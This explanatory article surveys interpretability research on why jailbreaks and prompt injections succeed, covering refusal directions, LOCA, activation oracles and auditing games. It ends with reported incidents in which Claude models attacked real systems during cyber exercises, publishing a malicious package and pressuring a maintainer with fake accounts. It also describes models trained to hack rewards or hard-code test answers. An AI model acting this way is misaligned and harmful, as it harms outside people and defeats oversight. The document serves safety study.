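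## What do methods that intervene inside the model show about why attacks work?

A language model splits its input into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A developer who suspects that the assistant leaked the code because it believed it was in a test can try to change these activations without changing the message.

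*Activation patching* is one way to intervene inside the model. The developer runs the assistant on a message that doesn't make it leak the code and saves the activations. The developer then runs it on the message that does, replaces one activation partway through with the corresponding saved one, and lets the run continue. If the code now leaks less often, that activation probably carried something that contributed to the leak. The message's words stay the same, so this avoids the odd gap that deleting a heading would leave. But the developer needs the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), so an outside attacker or auditor can't do this to a closed model.

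### One direction for refusal

Most of this research is about jailbreaks. Researchers often look for a *direction*, a fixed pattern across an activation's numbers that represents a concept. They can then measure how strongly the pattern appears in an activation, and add the pattern or erase it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

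$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at many layers and token positions and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. Erasing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

This is good evidence that the direction controls refusal, because changing it changed the behaviour. It is less clear what the direction represents. The harmful instructions were also likely to be refused, so subtracting the averages can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead.

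They also studied one attack on one small model and found that it strongly suppressed the direction, while random text of the same length did not. This suggests that attacks may generally work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found partial support for this explanation. In most of the models tested, successful attacks weakened a direction associated with harmfulness, but the attacks that weakened it most weren't the ones that succeeded most often.

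### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. According to a post about the study, activations at the last token of the user's request tended to group by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

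To separate the two directions, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous because models also use "No" to refuse. When a reader of the post raised a similar point, the researchers replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional label, and that the direction may just make the model produce refusal words.

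Some attacks weakened the target's refusal signal without reversing its harmfulness signal. An attacker's report that "the target didn't realise the request was harmful" would probably be wrong about those attacks, even though the target behaved as if it were true.

Other attacks work differently. *HARC* (2026) compares how three of them affect the model's internal signals for refusal and harmfulness while it reads the prompt. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, the method that keeps rewriting its attack, lowered the harmfulness signal but raised the refusal signal. An attack that disguises requests as code suppressed both. With role-play and PAIR, both signals were strong once the model had started its reply, but too late to stop it.

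Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested for a common mechanism on a larger scale. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. On methods included in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models. When the researchers left one method out of the training data, accuracy on it was usually much lower and often worse than guessing.

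The probes had still found something that affects behaviour. Kirch and colleagues could use the best kind of probe to adjust activations and raise the models' average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, or lower it to about 5%. The adjustments were applied at every token and the requests contained no attack, so these results don't explain why any particular attack worked.

Refusal itself may have several parts. *Minionese* (2026) describes work from 2025 that found families of directions that can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because a request is unclear, but pushing a model along any of them had similar effects. A direction can therefore control refusal well without being the one that a given attack acted on.

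### What counts as a successful patch?

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied an attack that changes the start of the model's reply but not the request. The model reads the request before the altered text, so the attack can't change its activations on the request. According to a probe, the requests that the model answered under attack were no less harmful than those it refused without the attack.

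Kwon then tried to restore refusal in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Replacing the activation at the start of the reply with an average one from harmful requests restored refusal every time, but so did replacing it with an average one from harmless requests. The first result therefore doesn't prove that the attack had removed a signal of harm. Either replacement disrupted the reply enough for the model to fall back on refusing.

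A gentler change, adding only the harm direction to the reply's activations, restored refusal in 48% of 100 cases, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same size. The random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so a study that tried only one of them could have found the harm direction either far more effective than random or less effective. In a separate comparison, adding the harm direction to the first half of the reply restored refusal in 42% of cases, compared with 6% for the second half.

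This attack seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began, rather than by switching off its safety training. Kwon tested this by blocking attention from the early part of the reply to the planted opening. In a model with no safety training to switch off, this reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%. A developer would struggle to learn from the transcript which explanation is right, because it would look the same either way.

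### LOCA, a method for explaining one attack

If different attacks work in different ways, a developer needs an explanation of the particular attack that succeeded. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) proposes a method for this called LOCA. It looks for the smallest set of changes to a model's activations that makes a successful attack fail.

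LOCA uses a *sparse autoencoder* so that people can interpret the changes it makes. This is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, then rebuilds the activation from them. Each feature has its own direction. Researchers try to work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The method goes through these steps:

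1. Take a harmful request that the model refuses and a successful attack that makes the same request.
2. Match their tokens. The attack is often much longer, so LOCA repeats the tokens of the plain request until the lengths agree, or skips some if the attack is shorter. The fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn match one to one.
3. For every token and feature, estimate how much closer to refusal the model would get if that feature took its value from the matched token of the refused request.
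4. Make the change with the best estimate.
5. Recompute the estimates with that change in place, and repeat until the model refuses.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$d(i,v) = \left[\nabla_{h_{j,i}}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^{\top} v\right]\left[(h_{o,M(i)} - h_{j,i})^{\top} v\right]$$

$h_{j,i}$ is the activation at token $i$ of the attack, $h_{o,M(i)}$ is the matched activation from the refused request, and $v$ is the direction of a feature. The model's probabilities for the first token of its reply are $p_o$ for the refused request and $p_j$ for the attack. KL divergence measures how far apart these probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The first bracket is a gradient, the rate at which the divergence changes as the activation moves along $v$. The second bracket is how far the patch would move the activation along $v$.

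LOCA estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the feature's gradient by its difference between the two runs, then picks the patch with the most negative product. A feature with a gradient of −2 and a difference of only 0.1 has an estimate of −0.2. LOCA would instead pick a feature with a gradient of −0.5 and a difference of 2, because its estimate is −1. LOCA uses estimates because a long attack can have tens of millions of combinations of token and feature, far too many to test one by one. In Llama, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects and were least accurate in the earliest layer tested.

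Recomputing after each patch matters because features can interact, much as the manager claim mattered more when the message also asked for a table. LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja calculated all the estimates only once, at the start, and worse again when they averaged the gradient over all tokens.

The LOCA experiments used four open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The main comparison used 50 attacked requests, though the paper also gives 140 for the largest model. Each method could make up to 20 changes.

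| Model | Average number of changes LOCA needed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 to 8, in early layers |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 9, from the middle layers on |
| Qwen 3 8B | about 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 12 |

Two earlier methods often failed to restore refusal even after all 20.

### What do six changes explain?

In one example, a role-play attack got Llama to help with an illegal firearms request. Two changes at a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a feature usually active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature usually active after requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble harmless coding.

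At an earlier layer, LOCA needed five changes for the same attack, and they were harder to interpret. The first weakened a feature for which the researchers' notes list "no clear pattern", but they still take this change as evidence that the model considered it harmless to make up information. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely if the label is right. The researchers accept that they probably misread that feature. The experiment showed that the changes restored refusal, but people still had to explain why, and their explanations could be rationalisations, just as a model's could.

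The two sets of changes are compatible, because an effect at an early layer can pass through features at a later one. But they show that the minimal explanation depends on which layer the researcher examines. Even within one layer, LOCA picks the change that looks best at each step, so it can miss a smaller set or an equally good one. A developer who found six changes would know that they were enough to restore refusal in that run, but not whether the attack had depended on all six.

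Matching the attack's tokens to random tokens of the plain request worked about as well as matching them in order, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that most tokens of a refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, some patches may push the model towards refusal in general without undoing what the attack did. Kwon's experiment shows why this matters. Taking the patches from a harmless request would be a useful control, but the LOCA paper mainly compares its method with other patching methods.

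LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the first token of the reply matches that of the original refusal. This is easy to check, but in 10% of Llama's pairs the refusal and the successful attack already began with the same word. Many refusals and many helpful answers begin with "I". Kumar and Ahuja also checked full replies on 50 Llama cases, and LOCA again did better than the other methods. But they made all 20 changes before checking, so the result doesn't show that six changes would have prevented the harmful answer.

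The first token would be even less useful in the discount-code case, because the assistant might begin with the same polite phrase whether or not it later leaked the code, and it might never use refusal wording. In the document attack, the target may obey a planted instruction that looks harmless. A direction for harmfulness may be unrelated to either failure.

### A correlation that didn't give control

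Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to explain attacks through the connections between features. An *attribution graph* maps a single run of the model, with features as points and estimated influences as links. They made these graphs for Llama 2 7B on 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack, and four of the attacks succeeded.

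The researchers compared the maps using four measures. Only *path rerouting* was clearly associated with success, with a correlation of 0.461 (95% interval 0.189 to 0.722). It measures how much the strongest routes through the harmless prompt's map changed under attack. The other three measured the overall difference between the maps, features that became weaker, and features that newly appeared.

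For each of the four successful attacks, the researchers then switched off the three strongest newly appeared features. The main causal finding is that none of these interventions restored refusal. The paper's abstract states the opposite, that targeted interventions improved robustness, but its results report no such improvement.

Several things could explain why the features correlated with the attack but didn't control it. Wagle and colleagues point out that the three features accounted for only about 15% of the new activity, so the rest may have been enough to sustain the attack. They also chose features by how active they were, and a very active feature may have little effect on the output. Other features may have become stronger to compensate.

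I think a more basic problem is that the intervention didn't target the change that was correlated with success. Path rerouting was associated with success, but the researchers switched off newly appeared features, whose number had no clear association with success (a correlation of 0.163). To test rerouting, they would have had to restore the original routes. The intervention's failure is evidence against those 12 choices of feature, but only weak evidence about whether rerouting causes attacks to succeed.

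The correlation is also shaky. If none of the four measures were related to success, there would still be about a 4% chance that at least one would show a correlation this strong. There were only four successes, so one wrong label could change the result considerably, and the researchers' examples include two "successes" whose replies open like a polite warning. They generated only ten tokens per reply, though they report that one of those replies went on to give technical content when allowed to continue.

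The prompts in each pair also differed in topic, so any difference between their maps could come from the topic as well as from the attack. LOCA compares two versions of the same harmful request, but here the harmless prompt asked for something unrelated, such as an account of cooking techniques. On another 500 pairs with unrelated topics, the maps had so little in common that path rerouting was exactly zero for all 42 successful attacks and all 458 failures.

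A developer who wants control needs a different quantity from a correlation. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of causal methods for studying attacks, call it the average causal effect. For a feature that might make a model refuse, it is

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{refusal} \mid do(\text{feature on})) - P(\text{refusal} \mid do(\text{feature off}))$$

Each $P$ is a probability, and $do$ means that the experimenter switches the feature on or off instead of waiting for prompts in which it is active. Without that step, the experimenter can't tell whether a feature that often accompanies successful attacks helps cause them or is only a by-product, like the barometer reading, of something else in those prompts.

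The survey reports that only 1% to 2% of neurons have a causal influence on safety, mostly in early and middle layers. This seems to conflict with the idea that attacks spread their effects over many features. Both could be true if a small part of the network determines whether the model refuses but attacks can change that part's inputs in many ways. The 1% to 2% figure should also be treated with caution, because testing every neuron takes too much computation. The survey's framework instead uses a classifier's weights to pick out the important neurons, and those weights show only correlation until someone intervenes on the neurons.

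### Comparing a patch with a sentence

An explanation in prose and a result from patching usually answer different questions about the same failure. In the document case, they might look like this:

| | Prose account | Patching result |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "The target obeyed because the document looked official" | Resetting one feature makes the target ignore the instruction |
| Claim | A property of the document mattered | An activation mattered in this run |
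| Evidence against it | Removing the official look doesn't change how often the target obeys | The patch fails when repeated, or an unrelated patch works equally well |
| Left open | How the look affected the network | What in the document affected the feature |

A written explanation that credits the official heading and a patching result that credits an internal feature could both be true, and a developer can test whether they describe the same cause. Suppose the target obeys 60% of the time with the heading and 20% without it. The developer keeps the heading but resets the feature to the value it has when the heading is absent. If the target now obeys 30% of the time, the feature accounts for about 30 of the 40 percentage points that the heading adds. This would mean that the heading does influence the target, as the explanation says, and that most of its effect passes through the feature.

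If the rate stays at 60%, the heading probably works through another mechanism. If removing the heading doesn't change the feature at all, the heading and the feature may be separate causes. Neither result could have come from the transcript or the patch alone.

Similar wording is much weaker evidence of agreement. The feature might have the label "official documents", which matches the attacker's report but may not confirm it. Models often write these labels too, after looking at examples of text that activates a feature, and the model that wrote the label may have used the same familiar idea as the model that wrote the report.

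Labels can also be imprecise. Li and colleagues, who trained models to explain Llama's internals, checked how well existing labels from a public catalogue predicted when features would be active, and found an average correlation of about 0.43. Another model made the predictions from the labels, so some of the error may come from that model. The LOCA researchers took their interpretations from the same catalogue, though for a different set of features.

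No published study appears to have scored how well models' written explanations of attacks match internal attribution on the same cases. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) come closest in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, but they used ordinary reasoning questions. They had six versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, answer a question and then explain the answer. They used patching to map which tokens and layers influenced the answer, made a second map for the explanation, and scored how similar the two were, with 100 meaning that the maps had the same pattern.

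On commonsense questions, chat-trained models scored 25 to 39 and the versions without that training scored 13 to 34. But the score doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. If a target wrote "I ignored the heading", the heading could strongly influence both its answer and that sentence, and the maps would then match well even though the explanation was false.

A better comparison would check the content of the explanation against the result of the patch. Li and colleagues did a version of this by training models to predict in words whether a particular patch would change Llama's output, and what the new output would be. Researchers can check each prediction by making the patch. These cases were not attacks either, and the models had to learn from examples of patches that researchers had already run.

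## Do tools that read a model's activations explain its behaviour better than a transcript does?

Patching tests one change at a time, and someone has to choose that change first. Two newer tools use a language model to read the target's activations and describe them in words. An *activation oracle* answers questions about the activations, while a *natural-language autoencoder* describes them without being asked a question. A developer could use either tool on the activations from the moment the target obeyed the planted instruction, and get a plain-English explanation that seems to come from inside the target.

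### How the tools learn to describe activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it would read, the target. An oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, where the researchers add the target's activations. They trained each oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the target's standing instructions, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review was positive, and the rest were questions about which words came just before or after the activations. A developer can then ask a new question, such as "Does the model think this document comes from its operator?"

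Nobody has a list of correct descriptions of activations, so a natural-language autoencoder learns from how closely its second model can rebuild each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one, $\bar h$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many cases. The score is 1 for a perfect rebuild and 0 for guessing the average every time. The tools for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

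Gibberish would score as well as a readable description if the second model could decode it, and some early runs produced increasingly garbled text while their scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the describing model on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. They acknowledge that this builds in unknown biases.

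The finished tool writes four or five short fragments per activation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The tool's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

### Descriptions can be invented

These descriptions are also written by a model. Fraser-Taliente's team asked one oracle why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, and it gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

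An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also unreliable evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that, in which case it would be relying on a less accurate version of the transcript.

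Natural-language autoencoders also make false claims. One was given a text about Korean historical records and named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by having a judge model reward accurate ones. The descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training, so they limited it to a short final phase.

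All of these checks compare the description with the text, so they don't test whether it correctly describes what the activation does. Reconstructing the activation closely from the description doesn't test this either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description may identify an activation and still be wrong about its role, much as a number plate identifies a car without showing how its engine works.

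Fraser-Taliente's team ran some causal tests. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the couplet, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, Opus gave even numbers when the user had asked for odd ones, because its standing instructions said even numbers earned a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made it give more odd numbers.

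Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but not that the description corresponded to a belief. Editing the activation might have worked like adding "even numbers are penalised" to the prompt. In either case, the evidence came from editing the activation, but most users of these tools will only read the descriptions.

### The CHIVE test

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues used their CHIVE pipeline to test whether reading activations helps a model predict the effects of prompt edits.

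CHIVE first collects 30 responses from a target model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses in each. A different model uses the same question every time to count how many responses show the behaviour. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in model fees, excluding the cost of running the target.

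The researchers don't treat the investigator's explanations as correct, though they are often compelling. Their test uses only the measured outcomes. Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit shifted the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it shifted the rate by 15 or less. The researchers exclude claims in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

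Testing several edits to the random-number code revealed more about Gemma's error than a single edit could. Replacing "max" and "min" with neutral names cut the error from 26 of 30 responses (87%) to 1 of 30. Renaming "max" alone cut it to about 17%, so the error mostly depended on having both names. With "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong 57% of the time. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference, which ruled out that code as the cause. Adding a comment that explained the parameters only reduced the error rate to 73%.

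CHIVE also exposed a case that resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from first to last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Three tools, no improvement

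In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript from Gemma-3-27B and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. It did this with the transcript alone and also with up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder with written labels for its features. The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI and Google models in Claude's place. The score is the chance of rating a true claim as more likely than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

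| Predictor | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors on these 1,294 claims, and two of the tools clearly worsened Gemini's predictions. The tools also didn't help Opus predict the behaviour of a second target, Qwen3-8B. Making more tool calls made no difference, and Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to find better prompts and settings without improving the results. All four of the paper's authors had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural-language autoencoders, so inexperience with the tools probably doesn't explain the results.

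The tools usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge model checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims where the edit had changed the behaviour, and found a statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of them (0.6%). Checking every token of the transcript, instead of just those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour but also for 30% of those that didn't, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

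An accurate description of an activation can still mislead. In one case, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that name were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. With only the transcript, the predictor had noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

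In other cases the descriptions helped, for example by showing that Gemma was repeating a memorised claim about a piece of code regardless of its context. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The natural-language autoencoder tended to make Opus predict that edits wouldn't matter, so Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

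Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit with a different test. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read the tool's description of Qwen's activation at that square and estimated whether the square had caused the error. The judge's score stopped improving after the first fifth of the tool's training. A redesigned tool that could read many layers and earlier parts of the text didn't raise this score either, although it raised the scores on most of the researchers' other tests.

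Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case better descriptions wouldn't help much. The information may also be there but missed by current tools, or finding it may require access to the model's weights or to the connections between its parts. Neither study settles which of these is right.

### Training models on the outcomes

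Karvonen's team also used CHIVE's measured outcomes to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got from the transcript alone.

The researchers then tested whether models have privileged access to their own workings by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Training on data about themselves gave the models no advantage. This suggests that, in CHIVE, the models learned how the target tends to behave without drawing on inside knowledge. It doesn't settle the wider dispute, because Li and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task.

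Free-form explanations would be more useful than yes-or-no predictions, because they could name a cause that nobody had thought to ask about. The researchers also trained the two Qwen models to write such explanations, then had five other models predict the effects of edits with and without the explanations. The explanations didn't help before training, but afterwards they helped the weaker predictors and made the strongest ones worse. The Qwen models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and many were wrong.

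An experiment with planted hints shows how a model can become more likely to name a cause without its explanations becoming more informative. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-397B why it had chosen an answer that matched a hint, in 150 cases where the hint had changed its answer and 150 where it would have given the same answer without the hint. The second set measures how often the model names a hint as the cause when it made no difference, which Young's study could not measure.

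| Who explained the answer | Blamed the hint when it mattered | Blamed the hint when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the transcript | 91% | 36% |

Suppose a hint is equally likely to have mattered or not. If the untrained Qwen's explanation names the hint as a cause, the probability that it mattered rises to about 93%, although the 3% behind that estimate rests on only four or five cases. After training, the same explanation raises the probability to only 71%, and a verdict from Opus that the hint mattered raises it to 72%. Training produced many more explanations that correctly named the hint, but made each one weaker evidence.

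These hints came with multiple-choice questions. When the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, the untrained Qwen never named it as an influence and Opus always did, so neither model's explanations showed whether the opinion had mattered.

### Why the tools do better with planted behaviours

Researchers often evaluate these tools with *auditing games*, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an investigator tries to discover it. One game uses models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The activation oracles of Karvonen, Chua and their co-authors named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues compared the activations of such models with those of the original models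 and recovered the word for most of the trained models. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders' descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a harder test. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores answers during training. It had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Investigating agents with a natural-language autoencoder could discover this without searching the training data, and the researchers had not reliably seen agents do so with earlier tools. But the autoencoder began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held traces of the study. It also didn't help the agents find many more of the target's individual bad habits.

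*AuditBench* is broader, with 56 target models made by training 14 hidden behaviours into a Llama model in four different ways. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. On the easiest group of targets, tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the targets with the strongest training against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

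The best tool overall didn't use activations. It had a helper model write the openings of many different texts for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. The agent's success rate across all targets was 58.0% with this tool and 35.5% when it could only chat.

One target secretly opposed AI regulation. On one version of the model, the agent discovered this by chatting in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but two tools that didn't use activations reached 15. The agents also sometimes failed to use helpful output. Another target cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

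Karvonen and colleagues explain the contrast with CHIVE by saying that a planted behaviour often shows up as something that doesn't belong. If the prompt is about cooking and the tool keeps mentioning the moon, "moon" is a good guess for the secret word. In an ordinary conversation, they say, the cause is already in the prompt, and the investigator has to find out which of many visible features mattered.

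*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that training a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on unrelated text. An agent that could see those changes was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect. The explanation may be incomplete, though, since the training data for the secret-word models in the original oracle study was 90% ordinary conversation and the oracles still recovered some of the words.

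Our document attack is more like CHIVE's cases than like an auditing game. The official heading, the polite wording and the planted instruction are all in the prompt, so it would not be surprising if a tool mentioned them. Secretly tampering with the target's training data would be closer to an auditing game. Even then, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a model may be unable to put a hidden trigger into words.

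### Was the test fair to the tools?

CHIVE's predictors could read activations but not change them, so they couldn't use patching or the kind of edit that turned a rabbit into a mouse. Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason for this restriction. A predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and changing activations would come close to that. Their result is therefore evidence against relying on the descriptions alone, but it doesn't count against using them to choose an intervention.

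Nobody knows the best score a predictor could reach without running the edits. If 0.81 were close to that limit, even an excellent tool would have looked useless. Some improvement does seem possible, because the trained Qwen models beat Opus's transcript-only score by 0.015 and 0.033 on a larger set of claims that the researchers hadn't filtered for quality. These margins are small, but they mean Opus was missing something predictable. The tools didn't help on Gemma's unfiltered claims either.

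Defenders of the tools often say that they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. For example, the descriptions led the researchers to suspect the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian replies. Karvonen's team wrote short accounts of that behaviour and three others from the same paper, leaving out the causes, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at each cause. For every behaviour, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

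This weakens the claim that the tools were needed, but there were only four cases. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the accounts, which may have shaped the wording. Anthropic published one of the findings, about planning rhymes, in 2025, so the models may have seen it in training. A developer given three guesses also still has to choose between them. Opus 4.5 listed the faulty data first in only 3 of 10 attempts, so the descriptions may have saved some time by pointing to the data.

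The tools could be most valuable when no clean edit can test an explanation, as when a developer suspects that the target believed it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this belief in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being in a test. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, which is what should happen if the tool was detecting the belief. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the activations only reflected how artificial a prompt looked. Karvonen's team thinks the tools' failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for questions like whether a model believed it was in a test.

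In the document case, the tool might describe the target as treating the planted text as an instruction from its operator. The developer should then run the same tool on the documents that the target ignored. If the description appears just as often there, it doesn't explain why this attack worked. If it appears mainly when attacks succeed, it's a better lead, but the official look could still be causing the description and the obedience separately.

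## What happened when investigators checked a model's own account of its attack?

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work out whether a model had really believed it was in a test. During cybersecurity exercises, several versions of Anthropic's Claude had attacked the real computer systems of people and companies that had nothing to do with the exercises. Nobody had tricked Claude into doing this. In the most serious cases, its chain of thought contained a possible explanation, that the internet it had reached was only a simulation.

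### The incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from the company's own testing. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to retrieve secret data from a machine set up for the purpose. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package that it expected its fictional target to install. The package went on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI took it down less than an hour later. One of those systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's live database.

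The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July, during a test in which it had deliberately left internet access on. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintains it into accepting the code. The developer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

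### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the first three of the company's four cases. Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence for this was that Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation in its chain of thought.

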